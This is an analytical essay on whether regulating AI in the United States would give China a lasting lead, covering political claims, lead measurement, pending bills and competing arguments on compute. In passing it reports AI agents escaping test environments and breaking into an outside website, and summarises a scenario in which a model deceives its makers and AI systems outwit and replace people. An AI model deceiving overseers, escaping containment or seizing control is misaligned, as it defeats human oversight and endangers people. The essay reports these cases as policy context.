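# Would regulating AI at home hand China a permanent lead?

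## What the claim says and what it assumes

The United States and China lead the world in building advanced AI systems. In American politics, almost any proposal to regulate AI meets the objection that safety rules, or a deliberate slowdown, would hold back American companies while their Chinese competitors carried on, so that the United States would lose its lead and perhaps never get it back. Officials, members of Congress and AI companies have made this argument since at least 2023. Some versions claim much more than others, which affects what evidence could settle the question.

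President Donald Trump gave the shortest current version of this claim on 13 September 2026. When a reporter asked him about slowing down or regulating AI, he said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed. Trump said there could be guardrails but described none, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

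### A weak claim and a strong one

The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, made a similar but weaker claim. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), a longer text of the same Associated Press story, Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but did not want the country to "lose our edge" to China. A country can regain a lost edge, so his wording does not imply a permanent defeat in the way that talk of winning a contest does.

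The weak claim is that regulation would let China draw level with the United States or pull ahead for a while. The strong claim is that regulation would let China pull ahead permanently. A legislator can weigh the limited harm of temporarily losing the lead against whatever the rules would prevent. But the harm of losing it permanently has no obvious limit, which is why people who believe the strong claim tend to find nearly any rule too risky.

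Most public statements leave it unclear whether the speaker means the weak claim or the strong one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law professor's attack on the whole line of argument, collects many of them. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", which needs only the weak claim. Google's own submission called for policy that would ensure "that America's lead endures", which is closer to the strong one. Abiri summarises the doctrine as advice that states should delay or weaken regulation until they have "secured an unassailable lead". That is a critic's wording, and few of the people Abiri quotes put it so bluntly, but it makes explicit what "winning" has to mean to justify going without rules.

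### Five premises

For the strong claim to work as a reason against regulating, five things have to be true together:

1. Safety rules slow American developers.
2. The delay exceeds the American lead.
3. China does not slow down as well.
4. A lead, once lost, cannot be regained.
5. A lasting Chinese lead would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent.

If rules add some paperwork for developers but don't delay them, the argument fails at its first step. If rules delay developers by less than the current US lead, China gets closer but stays behind. If China slows too, because of its own rules, an agreement with Washington or a lack of new American work to copy, the gap may stay roughly the same. The strong claim fails in all three cases. The weak claim usually fails too, although China might still draw level if it slows by less than the United States does.

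If all of this instead favors China but the United States could later recover, the weak claim still holds, but the lead would not be permanent. Both claims could also be correct as forecasts and regulating could still be the better choice, if the rules would have prevented something worse than a lasting Chinese lead.

The premise that the United States could not regain a lost lead is stronger than it may seem. If the country fell behind, Congress could repeal the restrictions, and the United States could spend more and copy what Chinese laboratories had shown to work. The loss would be permanent only if something happened while China was ahead that made all of those remedies useless.

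Abiri lists only three premises that "must all hold": that a burst of speed can produce a durable lead, that governance measures cause enough drag to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than it takes away. The longer list separates two questions that the drag premise combines, how much delay rules cause and how much delay the United States can tolerate, because the evidence on each comes from different sources. It also makes the assumption about China's response explicit. Abiri asks whether deregulation could produce a lasting *American* lead, whereas the strong claim is about a lasting *Chinese* one. A reason to expect an American lead to last, such as American control over advanced chips, does not necessarily apply to a Chinese lead.

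The claim is demanding because all five of its premises must be true. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). This calculation is a little unfair to the claim, because the premises are not independent. If AI were about to improve extremely fast, a lost lead would be harder to regain and a lasting Chinese lead would also be more dangerous. A permanent loss also doesn't have to be probable to deserve attention. Defenders of the claim need only show that the chance of all five is high enough for the risk to outweigh the benefits of regulation. But advocates of regulation can reason in the same way about the disasters they fear, some of which would also be permanent, so neither side can assume that the harm it fears is the greater one.

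### Measuring a lead

The frontier means the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Two quantities describe how far a follower is behind it, and people often confuse them. The lead in time, or lag, is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader is than the follower at one moment, on a stated measure.

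The size of the capability gap that a six-month lag produces depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose capability on some measure doubles every six months. A leader six months ahead is then twice as capable as the follower. If capability instead doubles every month, the leader doubles six times over the same lag and is 64 times as capable. In general, with a steady lag of *L* months and a steady doubling time of *d* months, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2 to the power *L*/*d*.

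The delay a rule causes should be compared with the lead in time, and the kind of delay matters. If the American lead were eight months (again, a number for illustration only), a review that held up every model for three months, while work on the next one went on, would cut the lead to five. A rule that slowed the work itself would keep shrinking the lead for as long as it stayed in force. If Chinese progress did not change, the eight-month lead would last 80 months with American progress at nine-tenths of its old pace, and 16 months at half.

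That calculation treats Chinese progress as something that happens on its own, and in part it does not. Several things tie the two countries together:

- **Compute** is the chips, and the calculations they perform, that developers use to train and run AI models. **Export controls** are American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. They are an attempt to keep compute scarce there, and if they work they give the United States more time to spend on safety.
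- **Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it takes on some of the stronger model's abilities. A follower can use it to make up for some of the compute it lacks.
- An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published them, rivals abroad have them too.

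Distillation and open-weight release both help a follower stay close, so the United States has a smaller lead that its own rules could erode. But to the extent that Chinese developers advance by learning from American models, slower American progress also gives them less to learn from. If China were ahead, American companies could use the same methods to stay close, at least if Chinese developers kept publishing their models or selling access to them.

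Explaining how a lead could become permanent takes a few more concepts. Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may be slow, taking years, or fast. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. In the invented example above, if the doubling time fell from six months to one month, a six-month lag would go from a factor of 2 to a factor of 64. Even a lead that large would not give permanent control unless it were also a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. A country might be far ahead and still be unable to stop its rival from reaching the same level a year later.

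### How the dispute developed

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for regulation, including a federal agency to license the most capable models. China was already part of the discussion. That July, Abiri notes, Amodei warned the same subcommittee of grave threats to national security from AI within two to three years, and argued that a pause in American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries. Three years later Amodei was leading the call to slow down.

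The federal government turned against regulation when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, whose requirements the White House called "onerous". He then signed Executive Order 14179, whose stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The companies also changed their public position. When Altman testified in the Senate again in May 2025, this time he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (quoted in Abiri).

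That same month the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The claim failed its first big test in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium after opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. By November, Republican lawmakers were seeking support for a similar measure, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

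The dispute changed in September 2026, because the people asking for a slowdown now ran the companies that would have to slow down. Amodei wanted pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, and that Trump and his allies dismissed their worries as overblown or self-serving.

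One of those allies, the investor David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, answered that the companies set the pace themselves and could agree not to build superintelligence. He may have meant this as a taunt, but taken literally it is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, because a slowdown that American companies choose would give China as much time as one that Congress imposes.

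What came out of that month was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies at the frontier should set up:

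- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not break into outside systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
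- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law. For now the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models, so the accord did not give Amodei the slowdown he had asked for. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

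### Where the law stands in December 2026

No federal statute governs how American companies develop frontier models. The federal rules that the claim's supporters warn against are therefore still proposals, and they vary widely in how much they could delay those companies.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Frontier developers would have to prepare risk plans before releasing a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also covers reports of critical safety incidents and independent verification organisations. In return, the states would lose much of their power over AI development for three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed a California law on publishing summaries of training data among those the draft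 would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July. The largest developers would face independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, so small firms would be exempt. Obernolte, its sponsor, said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", in effect denying that such rules would slow developers enough to matter.

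The September draft from Senate negotiators is a harder case. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, says the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block could hold up a model for months. But a day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

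The states have gone further. California and New York enacted laws on frontier developers in 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counted three state frontier laws that the June draft could override. Congress has not passed that draft or any other that would override them.

The November 2026 elections may have made federal rules more likely. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite among members of the new Congress for what he considers heavy-handed regulation. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

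## The case that regulation would hand China a lasting lead

Since returning to office, Trump has resisted rules on AI because he does not want to risk the United States' lead over China. Presenting his AI plan in July 2025, he promised that America would win the race "because we will not allow any foreign nation to beat us" (Michigan Public, 2025). That November he urged Congress to override state AI laws, saying that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America" if it did (Quartz). In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (PBS). In July 2026, Subramanian's *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but ‘as little as possible’* reported that Trump accepted the need for some standards.

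Only the November remark implies a permanent lead, and that lead is American. Vice President J.D. Vance has come closest of any official to describing a permanent Chinese lead. His best-known speech on AI, at a summit in Paris in February 2025, made a mostly economic case. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

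Three months later the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pethokoukis' *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (2025) reprinted the exchange. This is about the strongest form of the claim, but Vance put it as a question, and he was talking about a complete pause in an emergency, which is a much bigger step than requiring audits or incident reports. He has since sounded less comfortable with the technology, and Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his tone with the administration's general enthusiasm.

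Mike Johnson also argued against a halt, saying on CNN on 13 September 2026 that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). He wanted company leaders to meet members of Congress and work out "what the right balance is" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that losing the edge would have "serious national security implications for every American family". In the same remarks, he said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

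The companies had used similar terms in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI included its warning about 2030 in its reply. In its reply, which Abiri quotes, Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

Six arguments lie behind these statements. Most of them support only the weak claim.

### A lead of only a few months

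David Sacks made the most precise case in June 2026, when he told Fox Business, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He was objecting to "an FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* also reported his fear that Americans would overreact and "hand this incredible technology to China". If approval took nine months and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, the American lead in released models would disappear.

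Sacks does not object to every kind of review. Six days before that interview, Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before releasing them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the final text allowed 30. According to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), Sacks welcomed the change because companies could now take part without delaying new models. Ninety days is between a third and a half of the lead he described, so his concern about the earlier draft was reasonable on his own numbers. But he evidently thinks the government can examine a model before release without the country losing its position, if the review is quick.

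This argument is stronger if the US lead is small, but its supporters disagree about how small it is. In January 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a tremendous amount", but PolitiFact reported that industry leaders and experts put Chinese models just a few months behind. In June 2025, Sacks had put the lead at three to six months while giving the same warning about excessive regulation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). If Sacks is right, American developers can lose much less time before falling behind than if Trump is right. Even then, a country that starts six months ahead and loses seven months ends up one month behind, and that alone would not stop it from catching up.

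### Rules that pile up

Opponents of regulation worry about even a month's delay partly because they expect modest rules to lead to heavier ones. They point to Europe, and Vance said in Paris that the EU's data protection law leaves small firms either facing "endless legal compliance costs" or blocking European users. Trump has a similar complaint about 50 different state rulebooks, though his concern is that rules will multiply across states rather than over time.

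Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay in favour of safety rules, concedes that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones. By its account, the next requests would be outside safety audits and a way to verify where advanced chips are, which might add another 1 per cent to the burden. Most people who discuss a full pause want China to join it. But this is a sympathiser's guess about the next round of proposals, and it is little guide to what Congress might pass in a hurry after a serious accident.

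Whether rules accumulate matters to the claim that China's lead would be permanent, because repeal is the obvious remedy if the United States falls behind. Repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, and companies that have already paid to comply may even prefer to keep it. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. An order is easier to undo than a law, but Congress would have an unusually good reason to act if China had just taken the lead. Accumulated rules could therefore make a Chinese lead last longer, but something else would have to make it permanent.

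### AI that speeds up AI research

The argument that a lead would last usually relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The first developer to reach it would move further ahead every month, so a rival that reached it six months later would keep falling further behind. On this view, even a short regulatory delay at the wrong moment could put the United States permanently behind China.

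This is the only one of the six arguments that could support the strong claim, and it is the one politicians mention least. Trump, Johnson and Sacks did not use it in any of the remarks above, but Vance has at least encountered it. He told Douthat that he had read a paper, which Pethokoukis identifies as *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In it, a fictional American company builds AI agents that help with AI research, until a model starts deceiving its makers and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to halt. People keep control if the committee slows down, but if it races on, the AI systems outwit people and finally replace them. The scenario does describe AI speeding up AI research, but the resulting lead is of little use to the country that races to get it.

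### Customers, standards and weapons

Being first also has commercial value. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the ecosystem that everyone else builds on. Vance told the Paris summit that American AI should remain "the gold standard" and the United States "the partner of choice" for other countries. In November 2025 Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang called it vital for America to win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". Businesses that have built their products on one supplier's models and chips face a cost if they switch, and the supplier can spend the income from those businesses on its next generation of technology. According to a 2025 Senate Commerce Committee document, the country leading in AI "will shape" the global order of this century.

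American companies could lose customers in this way if rules delay the release of their models, and some of those customers would be slow to come back. Leavy also objects that the slowdown Amodei proposed would require a model's owner to be able to withdraw it, which is impossible with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Such rules might push American companies out of the open-weight market.

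But Leavy also reports that China already leads that market. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months, and developing countries are adopting Chinese systems quickly. This happened while no federal statute restricted American frontier developers. JPMorgan, quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), attributed China's strength to cost, openness and distribution. Regulation might add to a disadvantage that American companies have for other reasons. Since customers do change suppliers when the difference in price or quality is big enough, the argument supports the weak claim, or at most a version of it measured in years.

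The military argument has higher stakes. A country whose models are first to find serious flaws in software can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, and break into other countries' systems while they are still exposed. Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". In May 2026 he warned that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Six months without such a weapon while a rival has one would be dangerous, which is probably the best reason to take even the weak claim seriously. The loss would be permanent only if the rival used those months to stop the United States from ever building its own.

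### A law that stops at the border

American law would not bind developers in China. Both claims depend on this point, which nobody disputes in the narrow legal sense. Johnson expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to make commitments to each other on AI, but he rejected a transnational agency to regulate it. Supporters of the argument add that the leading country is better placed to deal with AI's dangers. Trump suggested in September that winning would help with those risks, as Superville and Tang reported. If that is right, a country that slowed down on its own would give up safety as well as its lead.

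According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. A government's legal freedom to continue at full speed doesn't settle whether it will, because it may have its own reasons to slow down.

### Fragile now, durable later

The strong claim, that China's lead would be permanent, assumes both that a follower can fairly easily close a gap of six or nine months once the leader slows and that the United States, once behind, could not do the same to China. Of these arguments, only the one about self-improvement addresses the tension between those assumptions. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and Abiri concludes that deregulation cannot give America a lasting lead when advantages disappear that fast. The same reasoning implies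 that American regulation cannot give China a lasting lead either.

The United States might find it harder to catch up than China does now, because China could keep its best models secret once it was ahead while American rules stayed in force. That would slow an American recovery but not prevent it, and it would happen only if Congress did nothing for years.

A much better answer is that leads will become more durable. As long as people do most of the research, leads are short because followers can learn from published work, hire experienced staff and imitate finished products. Past some threshold, most likely recursive self-improvement, the leader improves faster than anyone can copy it, and whoever is ahead at that point stays ahead. Leads can then be fragile now and durable later without contradiction, because the two claims describe different periods. It would take evidence and some mathematics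 to determine whether such a threshold exists, and how far apart the two countries would have to be when the first of them crossed it. But anyone who gives this answer also takes on several other commitments, which most of the claim's supporters have not accepted.

On this theory, the permanent lead goes to whichever country crosses the threshold first, so a delay matters only if it changes which country that is. If the United States is nine months ahead and rules delay it by three months, it still crosses first and gains the permanent lead. A delay years before the threshold may not matter either, because there is time to make it up. Supporters therefore have to argue that the threshold is near and that the rule in question would use up the whole lead before the United States reached it.

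They also have to take the dangers seriously. Sacks has described fear of AI as "almost like a moral panic" and said there was "very little evidence" of imminent catastrophe. Trump said people were warning of things that "won't happen". Vance promised in Paris that AI would never replace human beings. But AI that improves itself so fast that a superpower can never catch up is very close to what the people giving these warnings fear. It is hard to see how such AI could be close enough to make a Chinese lead permanent but too remote to justify safety rules. A consistent supporter would say that such systems are coming and are dangerous, but that China's government having them first would be worse than the added risk of hurrying. That is a serious position, and it resembles Vance's answer to Douthat more than anything Sacks or Trump has said.

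The threshold also limits which regulations the claim counts against. Rules that slow frontier research might affect which country first automates AI research, but privacy law, protections for children and most rules about how businesses use finished models have almost no bearing on it. The threshold therefore gives no reason to remove state AI laws in general.

If the first country to reach a critical level of AI gains a permanent lead, then helping China get there sooner is at least as bad as slowing American companies down. Advanced chips would help China a great deal, yet PolitiFact noted that by January 2026 the Trump administration had loosened some of its export controls on them.

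### Who gains from the argument

Because of this inconsistency, some critics doubt that fear of China is the real motive. Lee (2025) wrote in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* that Washington treats China as "a useful bogeyman" until technology companies want to sell there. Huang's statements fit this description fairly well. In the same month that he called an American victory vital, he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win. His company stands to profit from both building faster at home and selling more freely abroad.

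Technology companies argued that regulation would help China for years before anyone proposed rules for frontier models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has collected examples. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included a prepared answer to calls to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg also warned that requiring consent for facial recognition risked leaving American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former senior security officials then signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The following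 year a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the race with China to argue against a federal privacy bill.

Part of the argument in those disputes, that China was leaving its own companies alone, was wrong. China was toughening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, two of its largest companies, and building up a body of data protection law. The record suggests that companies will bring up China against almost any rule that would cost them money, so their bringing it up against frontier AI rules is weak evidence that those rules are dangerous. Abiri adds that politicians also benefit from bringing up China, because a race against a rival is a simpler story than the details of AI policy.

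People who favor regulation or a slowdown have interests too. Trump's allies call the companies' safety warnings self-serving, and Vance argued in Paris that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established firms, which can afford to comply more easily than new ones. Experts quoted by Qi in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in the matter, think American companies want a slowdown to hold back Chinese competitors. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down. Amodei did pair his proposal with a call for tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would help Anthropic commercially.

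None of this shows whether regulation would cost the United States its lead. A company or politician can benefit from a conclusion and still be right. Interests matter more when someone asks the public to take an estimate on trust, such as how many months ahead the country is or how long a review would delay a model. An admission can also be more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. Amodei had good reason to play down the problem of China carrying on alone, but he called it the hardest part of his own plan.

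## The opposing cases for regulating or slowing down

People who want to regulate AI or slow it down answer the claim in different ways, and they also disagree widely about the facts. Law professor Gilad Abiri and Avi Parrack, a researcher writing for the research organisation Forethought, argue that the United States can safely lose some time. Anthropic and Dario Amodei treat the American lead as valuable, and want the country to defend it and use part of it for safety. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the lead is far too short for that, so China has to slow down as well.

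### Leads that leak away

Abiri calls the policy of deregulating to stay ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice", and attacks its three premises about lasting leads, regulatory drag and security.

Abiri argues that a lead will not last because know-how spreads in too many ways to stop. The cost of running AI models fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so latecomers can now afford what only the leaders could before. Developers released about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023 as open source. Researchers change jobs and take their methods with them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's best models with a training run that cost about $6 million, using a type of chip that export controls had restricted. Abiri grants that the full cost of development was probably much higher. DeepSeek did this even though the United States had roughly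 ten times China's compute at the time and had attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in AI in 2024.

The test scores that Abiri relies on probably exaggerate how far the two countries have converged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. But a test has a maximum score, and once the leader gets close to it, the gap has to shrink, even if the leader is still pulling away on harder tasks. The figures are good evidence that leads were short in 2024, but people did nearly all AI research then, so they are weaker evidence about a time when AI systems do much of it.

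To judge how much regulation slows an industry, Abiri looks mostly at industries other than AI. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" in which firms could test new products under supervision, and those firms won authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual. In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration more money and fixed deadlines, and the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri takes this as a sign that a well-designed review can be quick. Yet 9.9 months is longer than David Sacks's estimate of the entire American lead. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do real damage, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. Abiri concludes that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does. That is reasonable, but it leaves a legislator unable to judge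 from the article whether a particular bill is safe to pass.

The title, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, refers to the way each country's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. Abiri sees a version of this in China. The country has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Baidu, one of its largest technology companies, had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. But the government had already dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft rules to support the industry. By Abiri's account, most leading Chinese models later passed the review within weeks.

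Abiri rejects the remaining assumption, that arriving first makes a country safer, because the lead is so short. A country that races ahead without safeguards develops dangerous capabilities sooner, and its rivals have them a few months later. At first the danger is mainly cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, models may be able to guide a small group through making a biological weapon, and eventually there may be systems that nobody controls. Abiri grants, however, that giving up oversight might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or achieve breakthroughs in defence. The case therefore depends partly on how much a country could do with a year's lead, which would be a great deal if takeoff were fast enough.

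### The advantage in chips

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also concludes that the United States has room to slow down. Parrack thinks America's lead consists of its greater resources, whereas Abiri thinks those resources have failed to produce a lasting lead.

Parrack assumes that pacing is a good idea for safety, and asks only how much it would harm national security. Pacing could mean, for example, capping the compute that companies use for frontier research while letting them keep selling and using AI. Parrack estimates that America leads China by a few months in research and several years in compute, with about nine times as much compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already made part of this argument, stressing that greater total compute lets American companies deploy AI more widely, try more approaches and reinvest what they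 gain.

More compute speeds up research because a company can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. The gain is less than proportional, since some steps have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. These estimates fit a square-root rule (√3.5 ≈ 1.87), under which a company needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast.

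If that rule holds, an American company could match its rival's pace with under a third of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5, or 29 per cent) and use the rest for safety, security and paying customers. If it spent twice as much compute on research as its rival, it would progress about 1.4 times as fast, and its lead would keep growing even while it was pacing. These are rough estimates, as Parrack says, but they suggest that a country with far more chips could slow down a good deal before it became slower than its rival.

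Compute also matters after the research is done. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many, in the economy or in the armed forces. On this view, the weak claim could come true without doing much harm, because equally good models would not give China equal power.

One argument for pacing is that haste causes setbacks, so slowing down might lose less time than it seems to. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have since delayed the company by weeks to months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of this, but one company's experience is weak evidence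 that a steadier pace is generally as fast.

Parrack also argues that a slower pace would give the leading companies time to protect their models from theft. They are not on course to be secure against a foreign government, and if China can steal a model's parameters or the methods behind it, much of the American lead could quickly disappear. Slowing down would help only if the companies used the time to improve security, which a cap on research compute doesn't guarantee.

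Abiri could object that Chinese models caught up despite America's huge advantage in compute. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI systems take over more of the research, because extra chips can then run more AI researchers. That is plausible, and it would make the record up to 2025 a poor guide to what comes next. But it is a forecast, and it depends on the same self-improvement that makes other people fear a permanent Chinese lead.

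### When the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections, and the figures above help to show how serious each one is.

China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. The ratio of 3.5 compares one company with one company. If four equal Chinese developers merged their efforts, they would have slightly more compute than a single American leader, and on the square-root rule the American company's research would be about 6 per cent slower than theirs. The American companies could pool theirs too, but they compete with each other, and some kinds of cooperation between them would be legally difficult without the government's support. Pooling would do much less to America's advantage in using AI. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for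 everything else. (With China's total as 1 and America's as 9, the remainders are 0.5 and 8.5.)

A second worry is that export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly. The effect on research speed would be gradual. If the ratio between leading companies halved from 3.5 to 1.75, the American speed advantage would drop from about 1.9 to 1.3. A failure of the controls would also hurt the United States if it had no AI rules, so this worry is mainly an argument for better controls. A long slowdown would add to the risk, though, because the controls would have to hold for several more years before AI reaches the levels that matter most. A delay of a few months would give China little time to buy or build more chips.

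Third, America might fall behind by accident. Nobody knows the exact size of the lead, and a government that planned to use up five months of it might have only four. On Parrack's figures, the mistake would be fairly easy to correct. If the United States slipped three months behind and then returned to full speed, at 1.9 times the Chinese pace, it would make up 0.9 months every month and catch up in a little over three months. This is the most direct answer to the strong claim, because it gives a reason to think that the United States, with far more compute, could regain a lost lead.

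However, the figure of 1.9 assumes that both countries have equally good models. A country that is behind not only starts later but also has worse models doing its research. If China's better models made its research 1.9 times as fast, the American advantage from compute would disappear, and if they sped it up by more, China's lead would grow. Parrack's argument is therefore strong if takeoff is slow, but much less certain if a lead of a few months greatly speeds up research.

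### A lead worth defending

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, starts from the same advantage in chips but takes a more hawkish position. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute grows into a "durable lead in AI itself". Companies with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Those algorithms get more out of each chip, and the resulting models help to build their successors.

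Chinese developers have stayed close, according to the paper, because American restrictions have gaps. They smuggle in restricted chips, rent others in data centres abroad, and distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies closed these channels, they might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company was already making this case in December 2025, when Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap.

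The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, Congress and the administration have tightened the controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and most of the world runs on American AI. In the other, the controls still have loopholes or have become looser, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains an advantage by adopting slightly weaker AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and selling it cheaply abroad.

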